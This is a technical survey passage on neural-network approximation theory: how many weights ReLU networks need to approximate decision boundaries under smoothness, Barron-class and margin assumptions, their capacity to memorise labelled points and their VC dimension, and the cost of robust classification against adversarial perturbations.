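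Petersen and Voigtlaender proved that ReLU networks with W nonzero weights can approximate a decision boundary of smoothness β in d dimensions with a mislabelled volume of order W^(−β/(d−1)). The number of layers depends on β and d but not on the accuracy, and is at most 44 for β = 2 and d = 784. Their abstract gives the number of weights as order ε^(−2(d−1)/β). The exponent there is twice as large because ε is the root-mean-square error, which is √v for a mislabelled volume v. In terms of v, the number of weights is of order v^(−(d−1)/β).

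The exponent comes from counting cells. If we divide the space of x′ into cells of side h, a polynomial can match a function of smoothness β to within about h^β on each cell. ReLU networks can approximate both the polynomials and the cut-offs at the cell walls. There are about h^(−(d−1)) cells, so an error of ε = h^β takes about ε^(−(d−1)/β) weights.

The same cells show why much smaller networks are not enough. Adding a bump of width h and height proportional to h^β to a flat boundary in any selection of the K cells gives 2^K possible boundaries, all of smoothness β. A network whose error is well below h^β must get most of the bumps right, so the number of different networks needed to approximate all these boundaries is exponential in K. But a network with W weights of b bits each can be described in only slightly more than Wb bits. If b grows like log(1/ε), W must therefore be at least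 of order ε^(−(d−1)/β)/log(1/ε). Petersen and Voigtlaender proved this lower bound for networks of any depth and any fixed activation function that is 0 at 0. They also found a single boundary for which no smaller exponent works as ε shrinks.

The limit on bits is necessary at this level of generality. Petersen and Voigtlaender cite an exotic sigmoid with which two hidden layers, of 3d and 6d + 3 neurons, can approximate every continuous function on the cube to any accuracy. The digits of the weights then encode the information that would otherwise require more neurons.

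In low dimensions these rates are good. For β = 2 and d = 3, halving the error doubles the number of weights. For images of 784 pixels with the same β, the error falls like W^(−2/783), and halving it multiplies the number of weights by about 2^391, or roughly 10^118. This exponential growth with dimension is called the curse of dimensionality. Because the lower bound nearly matches these rates, no better construction can remove the curse without further assumptions about the boundary or the data.

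One such assumption is that the label depends only on k features, each a smooth function of the input. Petersen and Voigtlaender showed that k then replaces d in the exponent. With 11 features and β = 2, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 32, regardless of the number of pixels. An image classifier could therefore be small if such features exist.

Petersen and Voigtlaender also proved a lower bound on depth for functions that curve between their jumps. The bound does not apply to label functions, which are constant between jumps. One hidden layer can reach the optimal rate for a curved boundary in the plane, such as the parabola.

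### Corners and cells

Smoothness in this sense excludes regions as simple as a square with sides parallel to the axes, because near a corner the boundary is not the graph of a continuous function of either coordinate. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026) extended the rate to regions that can be divided into a bounded number of cells with smooth walls. In the plane, a cell with interior is the set of points between two graphs over an interval, so a square is a single cell. In three dimensions, it is the set of points between two graphs over a plane cell, and so on.

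For walls of smoothness m, the mislabelled volume is again of order W^(−m/(d−1)), and the network's depth does not depend on the accuracy. The curse of dimensionality therefore remains, but the result covers a much richer class of regions.

The cells come from the theory of o-minimal structures, a branch of logic. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets, closed under operations such as union, complement and projection, in which every set on the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. One example is the family of all sets described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and another also allows the exponential function. Every set in such a structure splits into finitely many cells with smooth walls. The set of real numbers where sin x ≥ 0 belongs to no o-minimal structure, because it consists of infinitely many separate intervals.

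The theorem also requires each wall to extend to a smooth function on the whole cube with bounded derivatives. A disc fails this condition because the slope of its upper wall, √(R² − x₁²), becomes infinite at both ends, and cutting the disc into more cells over x₁ does not help. The problem comes from using the coordinates in a fixed order. One can avoid it by cutting the disc into a few parts, swapping the coordinates for the parts on the left and right, applying the theorem to each part and adding up the networks.

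### Barron-class boundaries

A different assumption removes the dimension from the exponent altogether. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, took the graph function g from the Barron class. Such a function is a superposition of waves,

g(x) = c + ∫ (e^(iξ·x) − 1)F(ξ) dξ, where ∫ |ξ||F(ξ)| dξ is finite.

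The slope of a wave is proportional to its frequency |ξ|, so the second integral, the finite first moment of the Fourier transform, bounds the total steepness of all the waves.

Caragea and colleagues proved that this class is not contained in the one E and Wojtowytsch used for separated classes, although the literature has often treated it as if it were. A function in E and Wojtowytsch's class is an average of ReLU neurons with a finite norm, and a finite first moment, or one of any order below 2, does not guarantee that a function can be written this way. The equivalence between a positive gap and a finite complexity still holds, because one can smooth the score between separated classes until its higher moments are also finite.

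The dimension-free rate comes from Andrew Barron's work in the early 1990s. A function in the class is, up to constants, an average of differences between threshold neurons. If N of these differences are drawn at random, the typical error of their mean at any one point is of order 1/√N. As in an opinion poll, this doesn't depend on the size of the population sampled. Keeping the error small at all points simultaneously adds a factor of √d. Caragea and colleagues could not verify a step in Barron's extension from threshold neurons to general sigmoids, so they gave a new proof for ReLUs that also keeps the weights bounded.

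Let B be the constant for which N neurons approximate g to within δ = B√((d − 1)/N). The construction with ramps and boxes gives a network with three hidden layers. For each box, the first layer contains the N neurons that approximate g and 2d + 2 neurons that pass on the coordinates. The second layer contains the two neurons of the ramp and four neurons per coordinate for the walls. The third layer contains one neuron that cuts off everything outside the box, and the output adds up the boxes. With M boxes, the network has at most 7M(N + d) neurons.

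For inputs distributed uniformly over the unit cube, the general bound of Caragea and colleagues gives a mislabelled volume of at most

12MBd^(3/2)/√N.

Halving this takes four times as many neurons in any dimension, compared with a factor of 2^391 for β = 2 and d = 784.

For d = 784 and M = B = 1, the bound falls below 1 per cent only when N reaches about 7 × 10¹⁴. Most of that number comes from the walls of the boxes. If the boundary is a single graph across the whole cube, no walls are needed, and a network with one hidden layer that computes the score G(x′) − x_d mislabels a volume of at most δ. About 7.8 million neurons are then enough to achieve 1 per cent.

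The error bound can also depend on the dimension through the number of boxes. Suppose the points of the cube [−1, 1]^d are labelled by the sign of the product of their coordinates. All the walls between the parts are flat, so they belong to the Barron class with a small constant. But a box cannot straddle two of the dividing planes, because the boundary inside it would cross itself and so not be a graph. Covering the 2^(d−1) parts with label 1 therefore takes at least 2^(d−1) boxes. The rate N^(−1/2) is independent of dimension only for families of regions whose number of boxes M and Barron constant B stay moderate as d grows.

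Caragea and colleagues also proved that the exponent is nearly the best possible. For uniform inputs, networks with W weights cannot beat a rate of W^(−1/2−1/(d−1)) for all boundaries in the class if the weights have limited precision, or if the depth is fixed and the weights grow at most polynomially with W. At d = 784, the exponent in this bound is 0.5013, compared with 0.5 in the construction.

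The proof uses the fact that the Barron class contains all sufficiently small functions of d − 1 variables with slightly more than (d + 1)/2 derivatives. Setting β = (d + 1)/2 in the rate for smooth boundaries gives exactly ½ + 1/(d − 1). In this sense, a Barron-class boundary avoids the curse of dimensionality because it is about as easy to approximate as a boundary whose smoothness grows in proportion to the dimension.

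### The tube condition

For inputs that are not uniformly distributed, Caragea and colleagues require the tube condition. It holds if there are constants C and α, with α between 0 and 1, such that the probability that xᵢ lies within ε of f is at most Cε^α for every coordinate i, every function f of the other coordinates and every ε up to 1. The uniform distribution on the unit cube satisfies this with C = 2 and α = 1. In general, the error falls like N^(−α/2).

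Without a condition of this kind, no rate is possible. Regions with Barron-class boundaries can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. If the points lie almost on a plane, a slightly rippling boundary can pass above any chosen subset and below the rest. A network of fixed size cannot reproduce all these labellings. Caragea and colleagues deduce that for every network size, some distribution and some region in the class give an error of at least 1/16. Even for one fixed distribution, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly as the network grows.

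The condition is strict because it requires that no function predict any coordinate from the others with much precision. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and a corner pixel of an MNIST image is always black, so f = 0 predicts it perfectly. The condition then fails because the tube around f = 0 has probability 1 for every ε. It fails for all 8-bit images, because guessing a pixel's most likely value succeeds with probability at least 1/256, however small ε is. It also fails for data on a smooth surface of lower dimension. The theorem therefore applies to noisy or spread-out versions of image data, not to the images as stored.

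### Data that avoid the boundary

The approximation of a boundary is only as accurate as δ, but errors within δ matter less if few inputs fall there. The margin condition makes this precise. For some constants C and γ > 0 and all ε > 0,

probability that x lies within ε of the decision boundary ≤ Cε^γ.

The number γ is the margin exponent. Uniform inputs and an ordinary smooth boundary give γ = 1, since the volume of a thin strip is proportional to its width. The constant C can be large in high dimensions. In the earlier example of a cube with side 0.99 inside the 100-dimensional unit cube, more than 60 per cent of the volume lies within 0.01 of the boundary, so C is above 60. If the density of inputs falls to 0 like the cube of the distance to the boundary, γ is 4.

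Separation is the limiting case as γ grows. If no input lies within ε₀ of the boundary, the probability that an input lies within ε of it is 0 for ε < ε₀ and at most 1 otherwise, so the condition holds for every γ with C = ε₀^(−γ). Conversely, if the condition holds for every γ with these constants, the probability for any ε < ε₀ is at most (ε/ε₀)^γ, which tends to 0 as γ grows, so inputs fall closer than ε₀ with probability 0. If two classes are a distance of δ apart and the boundary runs midway between them, ε₀ = δ/2.

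García and Petersen (2025), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, proved that for Barron-class boundaries under the margin condition, a network with three hidden layers and on the order of N neurons has error probability of order N^(−γ/2). The graph of G is still within a distance of order N^(−1/2) of the true boundary. Wrong labels near the graph occur only within 2δ of the boundary, where the margin condition limits the probability to C(2δ)^γ. Ramps of width δ at the walls of the boxes would worsen this rate, so García and Petersen make those ramps as steep as necessary.

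Using a hundred times as many neurons reduces the error bound by a factor of 10 when γ = 1 and by a factor of 10,000 when γ = 4.

| Boundary and inputs | Error | Increase in size that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2, d = 3, uniform | W^(−1) | 2 times |
| β = 2, d = 784, uniform | W^(−2/783) | about 2^391 times |
| Barron class, γ = 1 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Barron class, γ = 4 | N^(−2) | 1.4 times |

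The full bound also contains a factor of d(d − 1)^(γ/2), which grows with γ, but the larger exponent outweighs this growth. For example, with d = 784, one box, B = 1 and constants of 2 in the two conditions on the data, N must be about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ for γ = 1 and about 580,000 for γ = 4 for the error bound to be 1 per cent.

A margin alone does not remove the curse of dimensionality. For a boundary of smoothness 2 in 784 dimensions, a margin exponent of γ = 4 would improve the exponent in the error rate from 2/783 to 8/783, but halving the error would still require about 2^98 times as many weights. To avoid the curse, γ would have to be comparable to the dimension, which García and Petersen consider rather restrictive.

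The theorem still assumes the tube condition, but the proof uses it only for flat slabs along the walls of the boxes. Predictable pixels are therefore a much smaller obstacle than in the result of Caragea and colleagues, because one can usually move a wall away from a value that many inputs share. Bounds like these also lead to rates for learning from examples, and *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025) proves lower bounds that match those rates.

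### Do real boundaries belong to the Barron class?

The class includes some boundaries that are not smooth. For example, the region where x₂ ≥ √|x₁| has a cusp at the origin, but the two halves of its boundary are graphs of smooth functions of x₂, x₁ = x₂² and x₁ = −x₂². Sums of a few waves of moderate frequency have small constants in any dimension, and a Gaussian bump in d dimensions has a constant of at most √d.

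A general boundary is known to belong to the class if it has 2 + ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ derivatives, which is 393 for images of 784 pixels. Caragea and colleagues add that the resulting constant B is often large in high dimensions, so a boundary can belong to the class and still have a B too large for the bound to be useful.

Neither paper shows that the boundary between real classes belongs to the Barron class with moderate constants. The closest attempt is an experiment by García and Petersen with the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST. They enlarged the dataset with artificial images, made by interpolating between images of the same digit, and trained a first network. Finding the distance from an image to the boundary is computationally very hard, so they used the difference between this network's rescaled output and ½ as a stand-in. They then imposed a margin by deleting images at random, with a higher probability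 for those with outputs near ½, and trained new networks on the rest. The test error fell faster with more data for larger values of γ, as the theory predicts.

This supports the role of the margin, but it does not test the boundary. The researchers created the margin themselves, and a network's output is not a distance. Hajnal found that the digits 0 and 1 are linearly separable in the MNIST training images. Images interpolated between two images on the same side of a hyperplane are also on that side, so a flat boundary still separates the enlarged training set, and the networks' success is not evidence about curved boundaries.

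Any finite dataset is consistent with the assumption as long as no input has two labels. We can put a tiny box around each point with label 1 and take the union of the boxes as the region. Its walls are flat, so B is small, but M equals the number of points. The assumption should therefore be judged by how large M and B have to be for the distribution that produced the data.

### The ball

A second hidden layer can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed to approximate a curved boundary such as a ball's. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that for suitable input distributions, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons exponential in the dimension d to approximate the ball's indicator function with mean squared error below a fixed power of 1/d. With two hidden layers, a number polynomial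 in d and in the inverse of the error is enough.

The error in this theorem is the difference between the score and the values 0 and 1. For a classifier that applies a threshold, one hidden layer is enough to avoid exponential growth. Let q be the piecewise linear function that agrees with s² at multiples of h between −1 and 1 and continues in a straight line beyond, where 1/h is a whole number. It takes 2/h ReLUs, and between −1 and 1 it exceeds s² by at most h²/4. Give label 1 where

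q(x₁) + … + q(x_d) ≤ 1.

Within the cube [−1, 1]^d, the sum is at least |x|² and at most |x|² + dh²/4. Outside the cube, the sum is greater than 1 because at least one coordinate's term already exceeds 1. The only wrong labels are therefore in the shell of the unit ball where |x|² is above 1 − dh²/4. This shell contains at most a fraction d²h²/8 of the ball's volume.

The network has 2d/h neurons in its single hidden layer. In 10 dimensions, 720 neurons are enough to keep the mislabelled part below 1 per cent of the ball, and in 784 dimensions about 4.3 million are enough. At a fixed error level, the number grows like d².

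To match the values 0 and 1 as well, the network applies a steep ramp to 1 minus the sum, which adds a second hidden layer of just two neurons. The exponential gap between one and two hidden layers therefore comes from the difficulty of producing the ramp without a second layer. A classifier doesn't need the ramp because it applies a threshold instead.

Greater depth still saves neurons on the labels. For s between 0 and 1, the tent map T satisfies

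s² = s − T(s)/4 − T(T(s))/16 − …,

and stopping after k applications of T gives exactly the function q with h = 1/2^k. A deep network can compute these terms one after another for all coordinates in parallel, with two neurons per coordinate in each layer and one more to carry the running total. In 784 dimensions, k = 12 is enough for an error of 1 per cent, and the network needs 20,396 neurons in 13 hidden layers instead of 4.3 million in one.

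## Fitting every labelling of a finite set of points

The networks for parabolas and balls had to match a boundary throughout a region. A training set fixes the label at only finitely many points, which is a much weaker condition. A network memorises a labelled set of N points if it gives each of them its assigned label, whatever labels it gives elsewhere. For example, no ReLU network has a disc as its exact decision region, but for any finite set of points, some ReLU network gives label 1 to exactly those in the disc.

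With two labels, N points have 2^N labellings. An architecture can memorise all of them if, for each labelling, some setting of the weights produces it. Most labellings follow no pattern, so the network size needed to memorise them all shows how much arbitrary information the weights can hold.

### The labellings of a single neuron

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that one threshold neuron can produce. Suppose that N points in d dimensions, with N greater than d, are in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. The number of labellings that some hyperplane separates is

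C(N, d) = 2·[(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k objects out of n.

The formula follows from adding the points one at a time. When a new point p joins N others, a labelling of the old points allows both labels for p exactly when some separating hyperplane can pass through p. Counting the separations by hyperplanes through p is the same problem in one dimension fewer, so

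C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, as does the recursion. Three points that form a triangle have 8 separable labellings, but three points on a line have only 6, because a single cut cannot give the middle point a different label from both its neighbours.

If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its complement. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two missing labellings are those that give the inner point a different label from the other three.

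A hyperplane can separate exactly half of all labellings when N = 2(d + 1), and the share falls quickly as N grows further. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the share is half at 1,570 points and less than one in 10,000 with 10 per cent more points.

Hajnal found that 38 of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits are linearly separable. Each pair has about 12,000 training images. Even if the images are not in general position, Cover's formula gives an upper limit on how many of their labellings a hyperplane could separate, which is fewer than one in 10^2,000. The separability must therefore come from the way the digits are arranged, not from the high dimension of the images.

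### Projecting the points onto a line

A hidden layer of about N ReLUs can produce all 2^N labellings of any N distinct points. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves this by reducing the problem to one dimension.

Choose a direction a for which the N numbers a·x are all different. Two points x and x′ give the same number only if a is perpendicular to x − x′. Each pair of points thus rules out one hyperplane of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space. Sort the projected values as t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N, choose biases with b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < b_N < t_N, and let

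f(x) = v₁·ReLU(a·x − b₁) + … + v_N·ReLU(a·x − b_N).

At the first point only the first neuron is active, so the required value determines v₁. At the second point only the first two neurons are active, and v₁ is already known, so the required value determines v₂. Each later point determines the next output weight in the same way. The network has 2N + d parameters: the d coordinates of a, the N biases and the N output weights.

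For the XOR points, the direction a = (1, 2) projects (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) to 0, 1, 2 and 3, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Biases of −½, ½, 3/2 and 5/2 give output weights of 0, 2, −4 and 2. The first neuron is unnecessary here, and with s = x₁ + 2x₂ the score is

f = 2·ReLU(s − ½) − 4·ReLU(s − 3/2) + 2·ReLU(s − 5/2).

With threshold ½, label 1 goes to the strip where 0.75 ≤ s ≤ 2.25.

The decision regions of such a network are always parallel slabs, whatever the shape of the classes, and the slabs can be extremely thin. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) uses a lemma from earlier work to show that N points in d dimensions can be projected onto a line without shrinking the distance between any two of them by more than a factor of about N²√d/1.6. For 50,000 points in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the guaranteed gap is only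 about 10⁻¹¹ of the original distance.

### Fewer neurons

A network with one hidden layer of N − 1 threshold neurons can also fit every labelling of N points. Points on a line with alternating labels need all N − 1 neurons, because the label changes N − 1 times along the line and each neuron's hyperplane crosses the line at most once.

Points in general position need far fewer neurons. In *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988), Baum showed that N/d threshold neurons, rounded up, are enough, and that this is the smallest possible number. A hyperplane can pass through any d of the points and miss all the others, so two threshold neurons with hyperplanes just on either side of it can pick out those d points. After swapping the labels if necessary, at most N/2 points have label 1. These form about N/(2d) groups of d points, so two neurons per group give about N/d in total.

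For 50,000 points in general position in 3,072 dimensions, Baum's count is 17 neurons. But each neuron has 3,073 parameters (its weights and bias), so the hidden layer has about 52,000 in total, slightly more than the number of points.

A second hidden layer reduces the number of neurons needed, and the points don't have to be in general position. According to *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018), a network with one output and two hidden ReLU layers can fit any N distinct points if the product of the two widths is at least 4N. Two layers of 448 neurons are therefore enough for 50,000 points. The 200,704 connections between the layers again exceed the number of points.

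### Storing many labels in one weight

Vardi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters to about √N. Their network has width 12 and stores many labels in the binary digits of a single weight.

Suppose four points have labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. The binary number 0.1011, or 11/16, encodes all four. The first digit b₁ of a number b between 0 and 1 is 1 exactly when b ≥ ½, and 2b − b₁ moves the remaining digits one place to the left. If b has finitely many digits, a steep ramp made of two ReLUs computes b₁ exactly. A deep, narrow network can therefore extract the digits one after another.

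The full construction has three stages:

1. The network projects the points onto a line and stretches the line until neighbouring values are at least 2 apart. The whole-number part of each value then serves as the point's address.
2. The sorted points form about √N blocks of about √N points each. For each block, one long number lists the addresses and another lists the labels. A piecewise linear function that is constant on each block supplies the two numbers for the block containing the input, which takes about √N parameters.
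3. The network reads the addresses in the block one by one, compares each with the input's own address, and outputs the label that belongs to the match. This takes about √N rounds.

For a fixed dimension, the total number of parameters is of order √(N log N) if the number of labels and the inverse of the smallest distance between points grow no faster than a power of N. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved a bound of √N, up to logarithmic factors, for transformers, the architecture of most language models, when each input sequence has one label.

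| Network | Condition on the points | Hidden neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of ReLUs | distinct | N | 2N + d |
| One layer of threshold neurons | general position | N/d | order N |
| Two layers of ReLUs | distinct | order √N | order N |
| Deep ReLU network of width 12 | separated | about √N | about √N |

*Orders are for a fixed dimension d, and the last row leaves out logarithmic factors.*

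The saving comes from the precision of the weights. The bit-counting argument used for smooth boundaries shows that a fixed architecture with W weights of B bits each can produce all 2^N labellings only if WB ≥ N. With 32-bit weights, a million points therefore require at least 31,250 weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for B up to √N, this bound is achievable up to logarithmic factors, using N/B weights of about B bits each.

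In practice the numbers become very long. Two distinct images in the format of CIFAR-10 can differ by as little as one step in one pixel, so for 50,000 such images the construction needs addresses of about 55 binary digits. The images are split into 224 blocks of up to 224 images, and the list of addresses for a full block has about 12,300 binary digits.

### VC dimension

A set of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of those points. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

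Half-planes have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points. If four points are in general position, half-planes can produce only 14 of their 16 labellings, and if three of the points lie on a line, no half-plane separates the middle one from the other two. In d dimensions, half-spaces have VC dimension d + 1.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, found almost exactly how large the VC dimension of a ReLU network can be. Among networks with W parameters and L layers, the largest value lies between

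c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W

for some constants c and C. With the number of parameters fixed, the possible VC dimension thus grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

The upper bound comes from counting sign patterns. If the N inputs are fixed and the weights vary, the N scores are polynomials in the weights, of degree at most L, as long as no neuron switches on or off at any of the inputs. A theorem by Hugh Warren limits the sign patterns of N such polynomials to about (kNL/W)^W, where k is a constant. Allowing neurons to switch multiplies this limit by a similar factor for every layer. Shattering needs 2^N patterns, so N is at most of order WL log W.

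For networks of threshold neurons with W weights, the largest VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth. Depth can increase the VC dimension of ReLU networks further because a ReLU can pass on the remaining digits of a number, while a threshold neuron outputs only one bit.

A ReLU network with W parameters has VC dimension at most of order W², whatever its depth. Memorising N points therefore takes at least order √N parameters, even with unlimited precision. The construction of Vardi and colleagues is within a factor of about √(log N) of this lower bound.

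### When points are very close together

For the VC dimension to be at least N, a network architecture only has to fit every labelling of one well-chosen set of N points, whereas memorisation requires it to fit every labelling of every allowed set. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a ReLU network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to do this if the points only have to be distinct. The √N result avoids this limit by requiring the points to be at least a distance δ apart. Halving δ adds only about one bit to each address.

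Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the saving disappears when δ is exponentially small. If δ < e^(−cN) for a certain constant c, the network needs at least N/6 parameters. The proof places T equally spaced points on a line and selects N/2 pairs of neighbours with opposite labels, which can be done in roughly T^(N/2) ways. Each network can match only a limited number of these selections, because its label changes only a limited number of times along the line. The number of label patterns that networks with W parameters can produce grows only like T^W, so W must be comparable to N when T is large enough.

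Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, studied the distances in between. For two labels and a fixed dimension, their constant-width network uses about √(N·log(1/δ)) parameters, as long as log(1/δ) is below N. Their lower bound is of order √N + log(1/δ), capped at order N. The bounds nearly agree when δ is a power of 1/N, but a gap remains for smaller distances. For example, if log(1/δ) = √N, the upper bound is of order N^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order √N.

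It matters that labels come from a finite list, because a ReLU network needs at least N parameters to match arbitrary real values at N points, however far apart the points are. Varying fewer than N weights cannot cover an N-dimensional range of outputs. A stricter kind of memorisation also requires the correct label throughout a ball around each point. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) show in *The Cost of Robustness* that this needs about as many parameters as ordinary memorisation when the balls are small enough, and more when they are larger.

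### One parameter, infinite capacity

For some activation functions, the number of parameters does not limit the VC dimension. For example, the classifiers on the real line that give label 1 where sin(wx) > 0 have a single parameter w, but they can shatter the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) for every n.

To see this, let θ be the binary fraction whose i-th digit is 0 if the i-th point should get label 1, and 1 if it should get label 0. Add a final digit 1 and set w = 2πθ. Multiplying θ by 2^(i−1) moves its i-th digit to the first place after the binary point, and whole turns do not affect the sine. The sine of 2^(i−1)w is therefore positive if that digit is 0 and negative if it is 1. For the labels 1, 0, 0 at the points 1, 2, 4, the fraction is 0.0111 in binary, or 7/16, so w = 7π/8. The sines of 7π/8, 7π/4 and 7π/2 are positive, negative and negative, as required.

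The VC dimension is thus infinite, but the same classifiers cannot fit every labelling of every small set of points. For example, they cannot give the labels 1, 1, 0, 1 to the points 1, 2, 3, 4. The first two labels require w to be less than a quarter turn, ignoring whole turns. The third requires w to be at least a sixth of a turn, so 4w is between two thirds of a turn and a full turn, where the sine is negative and the fourth label must be 0.

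A universal family of networks with no limit on size shatters every finite set of distinct points. However the points are labelled, the two classes are a positive distance apart, so some network in the family classifies them all correctly. The same argument applies to networks of a fixed size that use the unusual sigmoid Petersen and Voigtlaender cite, because they can approximate every continuous function. A ReLU network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so it cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets.

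### How much trained networks store

Trained networks make little use of extra digits in their weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how much information the networks retained. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained another family of small transformers on random labels and also found that storage grows about linearly with the number of parameters, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The rate evidently depends on the task and the training. The counting argument leads us to expect linear growth at a fixed precision, where no training method could fit every labelling of N points with only √N parameters as N grows.

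In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report a far better rate, but their parameter count leaves out the embedding table. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn between 45 and 49,920 random facts without error, allowing up to 40,000 passes through the data. For N facts, the required width d grew only like log N, so the layer's 12d² + 15d parameters grew like (log N)². The embedding table holds d trainable numbers for every entity and relation, and it grows with the number of facts. At a fixed precision, (log N)² parameters cannot hold N independent facts for large N, so the table must hold most of the information.

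They also varied the number of layers at a fixed width of 8, and the number of facts learned grew more slowly than the number of layers. In a ReLU network of fixed width, the number of parameters also grows with depth, so the possible VC dimension grows at least as fast as the square of the number of layers. The comparison is loose because the architectures differ and the training budget was fixed, but it gives no sign that training uses depth the way the digit-reading constructions do.

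### Sizes for one particular labelling

All these bounds are for the worst labelling, but a real dataset has only one labelling, which may be easy to fit. A single neuron fits two linearly separable classes however many points they contain. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, give bounds that depend on how the classes are arranged instead of on N. They cover each class with balls centred on some of its points. A ball can be large where the other class is far away but must be small near the boundary. The size of the network depends on the number of balls needed and on their geometry. If neighbouring points mostly have opposite labels, almost every point needs its own ball, and these bounds lose their advantage over those based on N.

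Their convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in an image, and shifting an image never changes its label. The networks therefore cannot fit a labelling that gives shifted copies of an image different labels, but one ball can cover all shifted copies of the images inside it, so adding those copies to the dataset does not require more balls.

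## Correct labels in a neighbourhood of every input

A network that memorises its training set can still give the wrong label to a point right next to a training point. Robust classification at radius r requires the classifier to give the right label to each input and to every point within distance r of it. An adversarial example is a point within that distance that gets the wrong label. The robust error is the probability that a random input has an adversarial example, and for r = 0 it is the ordinary error.

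The two-neuron network f for the XOR points is robust at any radius below about 0.35, the distance from each point to the nearest boundary line. Points with different labels are 1 apart, so a better-placed boundary could raise the radius to almost ½, the limit for any classifier. If two inputs with different labels are 2r or less apart, their midpoint lies within r of both and would have to be given both labels. Robust classification therefore requires separated classes, unlike ordinary accuracy. When the gap δ exceeds 2r, the distance-based score gives a robust classifier.

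Random noise is a poor test of robustness in high dimensions. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance t, and test points are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5t around the input. At most a fraction ½(1 − 1/25)^(d/2) of that ball lies beyond the boundary. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so random test points will almost never cross the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can reach it by moving the input a distance t.

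Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the probability falls exponentially with dimension and compared random and adversarial perturbations on small networks of an older design. They took CIFAR-10 test images with a known adversarial example and tried 2,000 random perturbations on each. Perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one changed the label of 2.6 per cent of the images, and those up to ten times as long changed 41 per cent. A flat boundary would give only about 0.02 per cent in the second case. The real boundaries must therefore have been close to the images in many directions, unless the attack missed much closer boundary points.

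### Fitting the training points robustly

Robustness on a finite training set is affordable. Measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, let training points with different labels be at least δ apart, and let r < δ/2. For each training point p with label 1, define

E_p(x) = ReLU(|x₁ − p₁| − r) + … + ReLU(|x_d − p_d| − r),

and let the score be the sum of ReLU(1 − E_p(x)/(δ − 2r)) over all these points. Within r of p, E_p is 0 and its term in the score is 1. A point within r of a label-0 training point differs from p by at least δ − r in some coordinate, so E_p is at least δ − 2r and the term is 0. The threshold ½ therefore gives the right label throughout every neighbourhood.

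The network needs 6d + 2 non-zero parameters for each point with label 1. We can swap the labels if necessary so that at most half the points have label 1, so 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 format need at most 461 million parameters. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, also proved a bound of order Nd, up to logarithmic factors, for Euclidean distance, provided r is below δ/4.

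Kim and colleagues studied how the number of parameters needed depends on the ratio ρ = 2r/δ, which runs from 0 to 1. They count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros. The network above has order Nd² + N²d parameters by that count, because each neuron has a weight for every output of the previous layer, although most of these weights are zero. Their upper bounds for Euclidean distance, omitting logarithmic factors, are as follows.

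| Ratio ρ | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with an arbitrarily small error |
| from there to 1 | N·d²·ρ⁴ |

In the first row, robustness requires nothing extra, but for 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, that row only covers ratios up to about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. With the measured gap of 0.212, this gives a ratio of about 0.3, although distance in this case means the largest change in any value.

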